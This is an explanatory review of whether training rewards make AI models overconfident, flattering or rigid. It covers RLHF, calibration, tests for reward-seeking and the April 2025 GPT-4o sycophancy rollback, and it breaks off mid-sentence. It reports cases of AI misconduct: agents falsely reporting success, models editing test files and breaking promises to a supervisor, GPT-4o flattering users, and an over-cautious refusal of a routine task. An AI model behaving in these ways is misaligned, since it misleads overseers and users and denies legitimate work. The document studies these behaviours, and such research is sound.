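# Overly optimistic and rigid AI outputs, and whether training incentives cause them

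## How training rewards a model, and what "optimistic" and "rigid" mean here

A language model is a program that predicts text. The assistants that people use for advice, research and programming are language models that companies have trained further. Some of their mistakes are systematic. An assistant may sound more confident than its record justifies, praise a weak plan, or repeat one phrase or refusal whatever the request. Sometimes these habits develop because confident or familiar answers earned higher scores during training. In other cases they come from text that the model imitated, a lack of knowledge, or instructions that the user never sees.

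In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Coding agents (models that edit files and run commands on their own) produce a different version of the problem. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed change to a shared code project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request still showed conflicts.

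According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

### Two families of behaviour

Output is optimistic when it is more favourable than the facts support. Examples are stated confidence that exceeds accuracy, praise that the work does not merit, forecasts that do not come true, and reports of success that the agent's own records contradict. Most of these can be checked against outcomes or records. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve, then state a probability of success for each. These probabilities were far too high compared with what it went on to prove or disprove. Yang and colleagues compared 435 agent reports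 with logs of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Excessive praise is harder to check because no log shows how good a business plan is, so calling the praise excessive depends on someone else's judgement of the plan.

Rigid output stays the same when the request or the evidence calls for something different. Examples include repeated wording, near-identical answers to questions that allow many different answers, defaults that persist despite an explicit instruction to drop them, and refusals of harmless requests. "Optimistic" and "rigid" describe text here and don't imply a mood or temperament behind it. The two categories can overlap. For example, opening every reply with praise for the question is both optimistic and rigid.

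### From base model to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which learns only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how a base model and an assistant respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, answered in two sentences. All the training that turns a base model into an assistant is called post-training.

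Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, but developers mask out the user's prompt so that the model learns only from the answer. SFT never shows the model a worse answer for comparison. The model learns the tone, certainty and stock phrasing of the examples along with their content. People wrote most of the early examples, but models now write most of them. Tülu 3, for instance, was trained on about a million examples, mostly written by other language models.

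The next ingredient is preference data: records of which of two answers a person or a model judged better. Developers use it to train a reward model, which reads an answer and returns a number. The usual link between the numbers and the judgements is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to every answer's reward would change nothing, so a reward model has no fixed score that means "good enough". If both answers in a pair overstate their certainty to the same degree, the comparison doesn't penalize the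 overstatement.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the assistant to score well. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the first has drifted from the second. The objective seeks the highest expected reward, minus a charge for drifting, and $\beta$ sets the price. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, included such a charge because a model that pursues the reward too hard starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

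It is worth seeing what this objective does to a small bias. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a starting model is equally likely to produce two equally good answers, one worded cautiously and one confidently, and raters pick the confident one 60% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that preference into a reward gap of about 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal solution produces the confident answer 60% of the time, matching the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so about 98% of the time, so a mild preference among raters becomes a near-universal habit in the model. Real training runs stop short of the ideal solution and real reward models are noisy, so the calculation shows a mechanism but doesn't predict how any particular assistant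 will behave. The formula also multiplies by the starting model's probability of producing each answer, so an answer it almost never produces needs a very large reward to become common.

The last stage replaces the reward model with a right-or-wrong check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with the known solution, or runs tests on its code, and typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This is the main way developers train reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Lambert reports that many developers drop the drift penalty at this stage, partly because such a check is harder to exploit than a reward model.

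A reward that is harder to exploit can still favour some behaviours over others. A check of only the final answer does not score how confident the surrounding prose sounds. If it gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong guess. The method can also only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces. Many teams restrict training to problems that the model solves roughly 20% to 80% of the time, because when every attempt gets the same score, training cannot favour one over another. For the same reason, a reward for abstention (declining to answer, or admitting ignorance) would do little for a model that never abstains.

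In practice, developers repeat these stages or spread them across several models. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with reinforcement learning, collected and filtered about 800,000 answers, mostly from that model, used them for a new round of SFT, and then ran reinforcement learning again. Several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes train a set of specialist models and then train one final model to match them (nine specialists, in the case of Kimi K3). This makes it harder to trace a model's habits to incentives, because a phrase that scored well in one model can reach a second model as text to imitate. The second model then picks up the habit without ever being rewarded for it.

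### Measuring whether confidence is too high

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. In the standard definition, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), a system is perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers to which it attaches confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct, for every value of $p$. The usual summary of how far a system falls short is the expected calibration error, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) writes as

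$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

To compute it, one sorts the $n$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, takes the absolute difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages those differences, weighted by bin size. If a model gives 100 answers, all at 90% stated confidence, and 60 are right, they all fall into one bin and the error is |0.60 − 0.90|, or 30 percentage points.

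The absolute value doesn't show whether a model is optimistic. A model that stated 60% and was right 90% of the time would also score 30 points, despite being underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) therefore also reports a signed gap, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence. This gap can be zero even when confidence doesn't match accuracy, because overconfidence on hard questions can cancel underconfidence on easy ones. The benchmark's main measure is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. The 100 answers above score 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 the model would have scored by stating 50% every time, without distinguishing between answers.

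A model can be right often, or tell easy questions from hard ones, without being well calibrated. Among the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench*, the most accurate was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always beat older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's probabilities for the 100 conjectures were much too high overall, but their ranking was still informative. Khaitan and colleagues found that the problems it resolved had, more often than not, received higher probabilities than the ones it didn't.

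Not all models are overconfident. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to identify who wrote public texts and to state their confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average but was right 5% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude models were underconfident. This counts against any theory that predicting text is enough to make a model overconfident, but the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what causes overconfidence.

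Figures like these also depend on the answer key. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering systems from six laboratories. Of the 167 wrong answers that came with a numerical confidence, 120 (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more. That share fell to about 50% under a provisional rescoring that reclassified some of the wrong answers.

### Where a behaviour can come from

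The most discussed origin is a reward signal, meaning any score that strengthens or weakens behaviour in training, whether it comes from a reward model, a right-or-wrong check or users' ratings. A behaviour has an incentive origin if it exists because training scored it above the alternative. Lambert describes how, under heavy optimisation, the reward keeps rising while the usefulness of the answers peaks and then declines. One of his examples is long, confident-sounding answers that score well without helping anyone more. A reward signal can also cause problems by failing to distinguish good behaviour from bad. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that training tasks take so little effort that models always do the work they report, in which case the reward would never have distinguished finishing a task from claiming to have finished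 it.

Bias in the preference data is a separate cause, although it acts through the reward. The reward model may copy its raters' preferences accurately, but those preferences are themselves the problem. Lambert lists agreement with the user, length, formatting and even the opening words of an answer as influences on judgements that pass into the final model. Biases toward length and formatting are fairly easy to detect and correct, but a preference for agreement is harder because it comes from the raters themselves and their rating criteria usually don't cover it.

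A model can also learn a behaviour by imitation, even if no score favoured that behaviour at any point in its training. A base model picks up the habits of its training text, and SFT adds those of the example answers, which another model with its own habits may have written.

A capability limit means the model lacks the knowledge or skill to do better, whatever training rewards. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". The correct answer is 1, and it seems unlikely that anyone rewarded the wrong ones.

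Finally, the prompt and the software around a model can produce behaviour that seems to come from the model itself. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears as their own turn in the conversation than when it appears as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence rose from near zero to as much as 60%. Prompts and software can also contribute to refusals, as when Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to "kill" Python processes on a server, a routine maintenance task. Lambert warns against blaming training alone for such cases, because deployment settings such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) also played a part.

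Several of these origins can contribute to the same output, so measuring the effect of each requires tests that vary one and hold the others fixed. OpenAI's account of the goblins, for example, involves a reward, reused model outputs and a system prompt. In the birthday case, DeepSeek-V3 evidently lacked the date, but that limit doesn't explain why it offered one after being told to answer only if it knew. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. Training on more birthdays would correct some of the dates, but it wouldn't make the model more likely to abstain.

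## Tests that separate a training incentive from a limit of ability

Suppose an assistant approves nearly every business plan people show it. Training may have made approval more common because raters liked encouraging answers. Or the assistant may be unable to tell a weak plan from a strong one, in which case a new reward would change its tone without improving its judgement. The answers look alike in both cases. Seven tests can help distinguish them, though some can't rule out a third possibility, that the assistant copied its enthusiasm from example answers.

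### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

The easiest test is to give the same prompts to a base model and its post-trained version. The base model should approve fewer weak plans if post-training rewarded approval, but no fewer if the assistant lacks the skill to judge plans.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares the base and post-trained versions of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The task was to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Both versions got the same plain prompt, so a difference in chat format could not explain the results. Across three collections of texts, the post-trained version told the two apart less well in 14 of 18 comparisons. Given one AI-written and one human-written textbook summary, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B leaned more towards "AI" for the AI-written one about 88% of the time, and the post-trained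 version did so about 68% of the time (converted from Laubrock's sensitivity scores). The base version had the skill, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the drop. Post-training can also help. Several base models were bad at judging whether negated statements were true, and post-training corrected their answers.

A base model may fail this test only because it doesn't follow the answer format. *It's All Training* (2026) trained two small models on Wikipedia and web documents, and neither gave valid multiple-choice answers until it had some post-training. Laubrock's statistical comparisons excluded any condition in which a model put less than 30% of its probability on the two permitted answers. Using the assistant's format for both versions doesn't solve the problem, because *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat template sharply lowered the accuracy of Qwen base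 models (from the Chinese company Alibaba). Another option is to write the beginning of an answer and let the base model continue it, as in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), but then the opening words influence what follows.

Many base models have also been trained on assistant-style text. *SynthTools* (2025) describes "midtraining", a late phase of ordinary next-token prediction that often uses data formatted as instructions and answers. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean baseline because newer base models such as Llama may have been trained on other models' outputs. If a base model has picked up a rewarded habit from another assistant's text, comparing it with its post-trained version shows no change, and the habit appears to have arisen without reward.

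When the base and post-trained versions of a model do differ, comparing them doesn't show which part of post-training caused the difference. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the post-trained version produced none in 9,241. The paper attributes the difference to RLHF, but the post-trained version also went through supervised fine-tuning, and four em dashes are too few to support a firm conclusion.

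Measuring the behaviour at checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) helps distinguish the two explanations. Behaviour caused by an incentive should grow during the stages that use preferences or rewards, while behaviour caused by a limit of ability should be visible from the start and shrink if the model gets more skilled. Laubrock had stage-by-stage checkpoints for three of the base models. On a sensitivity scale where 0 is chance and negative values mean that the model ranks texts backwards, OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, fell from −0.12 to −0.50 on textbook summaries during supervised fine-tuning. It then changed little, scoring −0.46 after preference training and −0.44 after reinforcement learning. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, fell from +0.43 to −0.04 in its supervised stage and hardly changed afterwards. In these two models, then,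 the decline came from supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns by imitation, and not from the later stages. However, one version of OLMo 3 got worse at judging chat messages only at the preference stage, falling from −0.09 to −0.30.

Even a clean jump at the supervised stage doesn't exclude an incentive further back, in the training of whichever model wrote the example answers.

### Auditing the reward, then changing it

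A more direct test compares the reward scores of paired answers that differ only in the trait. The approving answer should score higher if the reward encouraged approval, but it needn't if the assistant approves bad plans only because it can't recognise them. OpenAI's audit of the reward behind the goblins, described in a later section, is a test of this kind.

The hard part is getting pairs that differ only in the trait. Comparing the average score of confident and cautious answers in an existing dataset won't do, because the cautious ones might also be longer or have more typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had a language model rewrite each answer to change one attribute, and found that the rewriter also changed other things, such as correcting typos. Their remedy was to rewrite twice. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ that lacks the trait, the estimated effect is

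$$\delta = R\bigl(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)\bigr) - R\bigl(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\bigr)$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\mathrm{Re}(y,1)$ is the answer rewritten to have the trait, and the last term is the reward after a second rewrite that takes the trait out again. Suppose a cautious answer with typos scores 1.0. Rewritten to sound confident, with the typos gone, it scores 1.8. Rewritten back to cautious, still without typos, it scores 1.5. A single rewrite would suggest that confidence is worth 0.8 points, but the double rewrite gives 0.3, and the other 0.5 came from the typos.

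Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average if the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction and add to the reward independently of the trait. The first condition could easily fail for confidence, because deleting hedges shortens an answer and inserting them lengthens it. Direction does seem to matter in practice. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), where other models graded rewrites out of 10, GPT-5-mini gave plain rewriting 9.38 for adding a trait but only 7.97 for removing one. A method that first gathers evidence about the trait raised these scores to 9.60 and 9.32.

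A positive audit shows that the reward favours the trait, but the model might have had the habit anyway. To find out whether the reward produced it, researchers have to change the reward, retrain from the same starting model and measure again. If the incentive caused the habit, it should weaken or reverse when the reward does. If a limit of ability caused it, it should stay. This is the strongest of the seven tests because it changes the suspected cause. Few outsiders can run it on a commercial model, since they have neither the starting model nor the reward.

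Laubrock ran a version of this test that changed the training examples instead of a reward score. Every run fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. One group of runs added nothing else. Other groups added 1,994 judgements of whether German news texts were human or AI-written, with labels that were correct, random, or based on a stereotype that formal writing comes from an AI. A last group practised an unrelated yes-or-no question on the same texts, to check whether practice at giving one-word judgements was enough. Correct labels improved the answers on newspaper and textbook texts but made the model rank chat messages backwards, because some properties that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. A small amount of training data therefore determined the direction of the model's judgements.

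Retraining can raise a model's score even when the rewards carry no information about the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points for correct rewards. Something other than the content of the random rewards must have produced the gain. Llama and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the training algorithm amplified a style of reasoning that Qwen already had. Another is that Qwen's training data included the benchmark, since the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The review treats the dispute as open. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo 2 were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards but ended up with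 different results. A convincing retraining study therefore needs a comparison group with random rewards, and preferably more than one family of models.

### Checking whether the model knows better

If an assistant praises a plan and then lists its fatal flaws when asked again, ignorance doesn't explain the praise. If the cause is a training incentive rather than a limit of ability, the model's better knowledge should show up somewhere. Researchers can look for it by repeating the question, putting it to a fresh copy that hasn't seen the first answer, or examining the model's internal states. A fresh copy helps because, as the previous section described, models give more credence to an answer when it appears as their own turn. Repeating the question can also have the opposite effect, if the model changes its answer only because being asked again suggests that the first one was wrong. Researchers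 have also trained a model to confess, which the section on coding agents covers.

Researchers usually examine a model's internal states with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers inside the network. Laubrock's probes ranked an AI-written text above a human-written one about 83% of the time for chat messages, 97% for newspaper articles and over 99% for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance or below it, so the models seem to hold information about authorship that they don't report.

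A probe can find information that the model never uses. Classifiers based only on word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the information was readily available in the text itself, and a probe that Laubrock trained on newspaper articles ranked chat messages backwards. The models seem to have had a lot of usable detail but interpreted it poorly, so saying that they can recognise AI writing would be too generous. Including sixteen labelled examples in the prompt reliably improved the answers in 8 of 11 conditions for the chats and 4 of 6 for the textbooks, which suggests that part of the failure was correctable.

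The negated statements give a stronger reason for caution, because several base models answered badly on them even though the probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model. Those base models had not been trained with rewards, so a reward cannot explain their bad answers. A gap between what a model represents and what it answers is therefore evidence that the model has the relevant information, but a training incentive is only one possible cause of the gap.

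### Sensitivity and criterion

Approving too much can mean having low standards or being unable to judge, and signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, offers a way to measure the two separately. Call a good plan that the judge approves a hit, and a bad plan that the judge approves a false alarm. Then

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\bigr]$$

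where $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Sensitivity, $d'$, is how well the judge separates good from bad. The criterion, $c$, is how readily the judge approves: 0 is neutral and negative values are lenient.

Two hypothetical judges, Anna and Ben, review plans. Anna approves 98% of good plans and 50% of bad ones, which gives a sensitivity of 2.05 and a criterion of −1.03. Ben approves 85% of both, which gives a sensitivity of 0 and a criterion of −1.04. They are almost equally lenient, but only Anna can tell good plans from bad. If both moved to a neutral criterion, Anna would approve about 85% of good plans and 15% of bad ones, while Ben would approve half of each and still be unable to tell them apart.

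A reward for approval should bias a competent judge by shifting its criterion, the threshold for a favorable judgment, while leaving its sensitivity, the ability to tell good cases from bad, roughly unchanged. A limit of ability should appear as low sensitivity. Ordinary measures of calibration blur this distinction. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that they did not distinguish models with different combinations of sensitivity and bias.

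Sensitivity reflects more than ability, though. Laubrock found that post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average across the six model families. A model with sensitivity below zero ranks bad plans above good ones, so it must be using real information the wrong way round. Leniency can't cause this, because it moves every verdict in the same direction.

The criterion is also not a fixed trait of a model. When Laubrock raised the share of AI texts given in the prompt from 20% to 80%, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average and sensitivity by 0.14. Swapping the order of the two answer options moved the criterion by 0.78. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals, and its title gives the main result. A lenient criterion may therefore come from the prompt rather than from training.

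The formulas for sensitivity and criterion give infinity when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, so researchers usually add half a case to each count and one case to each total. The formulas also assume that the judge's evidence is equally spread out for good and bad cases. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* found that this was untrue for every model it covered, and more so for the post-trained ones. Sensitivity seems more robust than criterion. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), two ways of computing sensitivity ranked models almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), while the agreement for the raw criterion was 0.77.

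### Changing what the model believes its grader rewards

The remaining test alters a model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. A model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues gave models false beliefs about what the grader rewards and measured how much the models' behaviour changed to match (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The work was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research.

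The researchers fine-tuned the models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat the claim as an established fact. They didn't put the claim in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it there or recognise a test. The documents describe what the grader and other parties prefer but never show a model acting on the claim, so the models can't simply copy the behaviour.

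Teaching a model a single belief turned out not to be enough to identify its motive. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) over for-loops, and starts to write comprehensions. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have concluded that users want comprehensions too. In pilot runs, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership switched to comprehensions after learning that EU law prefers them, because it decided that the leadership must endorse EU law.

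So they set the grader against another party. One copy of the model learned that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ while the other party $D$ prefers its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. In the accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they call the difference between the copies the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

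Here $R$ is the share of outputs with the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other party gets a negative gap, and one that ignores both gets zero. To average over several features, the researchers converted each share to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting, because a share near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

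The other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation, which served as a control because it should matter little to the models. The features were three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. Each belief came with about 4,600 documents, and the researchers matched the amount of text on both sides.

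They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they fine-tuned 36 models, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three features and two directions, and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the grader gap rose from the early to the late checkpoint against each of the other three parties. Gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python tasks but small or uncertain on some other evaluations.

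A later checkpoint might be better at applying what it read. The flat control pairs don't rule this out, because better use of the documents would strengthen an existing leaning towards the grader but leave a pair with no leaning near zero. The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning, which supports this explanation. When Højmark and colleagues kept only the outputs whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the growth remained, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each grader pairing. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the filter kept at most 1.1% of early outputs on each of the ten evaluations they had added to their original four.

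The same method gave starker results for honesty. In one evaluation, the model can finish a coding task only by using a tool it has just promised a supervisor not to use. One copy of the model learned from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy learned the reverse. At the late checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. At the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the gap came from the second copy learning that the grader rewards honesty. Another evaluation, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

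To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to have known leanings: one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each copy was trained to please. On the other three evaluations, the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

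A more independent check came from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, which had trained two models on programming tasks that rewarded only passing the tests. Both had learned to edit the test files. The version of gpt-oss-120b that exploited its rewards had a much larger average grader gap on comprehensions than the unmodified model, 86 points against 33. The gap for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had already judged to have learned to exploit rewards less strongly, rose from 2 points to 15.

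The evidence for growth during training still comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. A gap of zero would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to rework their documents many times before the method gave reliable results.

### A rewarded habit is not yet reward-seeking

The fact that reward produced a habit does not imply that the model now pursues reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide what it does. An agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting targets for points and never finished the race. Reward produced that habit, but explaining it doesn't require assuming that the agent had any idea of a reward. A coding model might likewise have learned to mark difficult tests as "skip" because doing so was once rewarded, and keep doing it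 whatever it believes about its grader.

The converse holds as well. The grader-pleasing copy of gpt-oss-120b got its leaning from supervised fine-tuning, by imitating examples that the researchers had selected.

If a behavior is just a habit that training rewarded, it should therefore stay the same when the model's beliefs about the grader change, as it would if the cause were a limit of ability. A model that keeps calling every plan promising after it learns that its grader wants harsh reviews may still have learned that praise from reward. The audit and the retraining test can help show whether it did, while the belief test can help show how the model uses the idea of a grader once it has one. This matters for fixing the problem, because changing the reward and retraining should weaken a plain habit but may only update a reward-seeking model's beliefs about what is rewarded.

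### Why incentives and ability interact

Incentive and ability can work together, because a flawed reward encourages false claims of success more when the model succeeds less often. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to any report that looks successful, and an agent succeeds with probability $p$. The agent averages $p$ points if it reports honestly and 1 point if it always claims success, so always claiming success gains it $1 - p$ points on average. On tasks where the agent succeeds 99% of the time, the gain is 0.01 points, and training does little to reinforce false claims. The gain rises to 0.7 points on tasks where it succeeds 30% of the time.

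The effect of rewarding a model for looking successful is visible only on tasks where real success is hard. If false claims disappear as a model improves, that doesn't prove a limit of ability caused them, because the reward hasn't changed and harder tasks may bring them back. Greater ability can also make a model more likely to exploit its reward. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a model can't learn an exploit it is too weak to stumble on, and that Llama 3.1 8B resisted exploiting its reward where Qwen models of similar size did not.

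It helps to test at several levels of difficulty, including tasks that nobody can complete. To confirm that Redwood's models still cheated after the belief training, Højmark and colleagues gave them programming problems with one impossible test added. No amount of skill can produce an honest pass on such problems, so a claim of success can't be accurate.

| Test | If a reward produced the behaviour | If the model lacks the ability | If the model imitated text |
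|---|---|---|---|
| Compare base and post-trained versions | Appears or grows after post-training | Present in both | Present in the base model, or new after supervised fine-tuning |
| Measure at checkpoints | Grows in preference or reinforcement stages | Present early, shrinks as skill grows | Appears in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning |
| Score matched outputs | The version with the trait scores higher | No advantage needed | No advantage needed |
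| Change the reward and retrain | Weakens or reverses | Stays until the model gains the skill | Stays while the training text is the same |
| Check whether the model knows better | Better knowledge turns up elsewhere | It doesn't | Either |
| Separate sensitivity from criterion | Mainly the criterion shifts | Sensitivity is near zero | Either can shift |
| Change beliefs about the grader | Moves only if the model seeks reward | No movement | No movement |

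## Praise for bad ideas: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users and agreed with them far more than the old one had. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear when the facts warrant correction or doubt. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said a new reward signal had probably contributed to the behaviour.

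### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two posts on the episode, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, says the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. These anecdotes show how bad the answers could get, but they don't measure how common such answers were.

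By Sunday, OpenAI had decided something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

OpenAI builds an update like this by testing many small post-training changes separately and then combining them. The changes in this one were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

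The update passed OpenAI's tests. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that monitored a small group of users' thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and these users seemed to like the new version. But this test measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, the reward trains the model to flatter, and the flattery then makes the new version look better in the A/B test.

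Some of the staff who talk to each new model before launch warned that this one felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics look good.

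### What OpenAI showed and what it asserted

The first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, more detailed post said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

This is plausible even if the combined reward doesn't favour flattery. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a plain one, and a new signal from users scores it 0.2 points above. The total still penalizes flattery by 0.1 points. But if the starting model gives both answers equally often, the ideal solution from the first section (with $\beta = 0.1$) gives the flattering answer 5% of the time under the main reward alone and 27% under the total.

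OpenAI hasn't published evidence that this is what happened. The earlier version gave more balanced answers, so the update probably caused the sudden change, and a limit of ability is an unlikely explanation. But the update combined several changes, and comparing the two versions can't show which of them mattered. OpenAI describes the role of the thumbs signal only in an "early assessment" and a statement of what it believes. It gives no reward scores for matched flattering and plain answers, and it doesn't report retraining the model without the signal.

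### How much people's choices favour agreement

Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's ratings, but they can study public preference data. Sharma, Tong and colleagues did so in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), after finding sycophancy in five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants commented more positively on the same argument, poem or solution to a mathematics problem when the user claimed to like it, and more negatively when the user claimed to dislike it.

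To see whether human choices encourage this, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers for the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. Sharma and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression:

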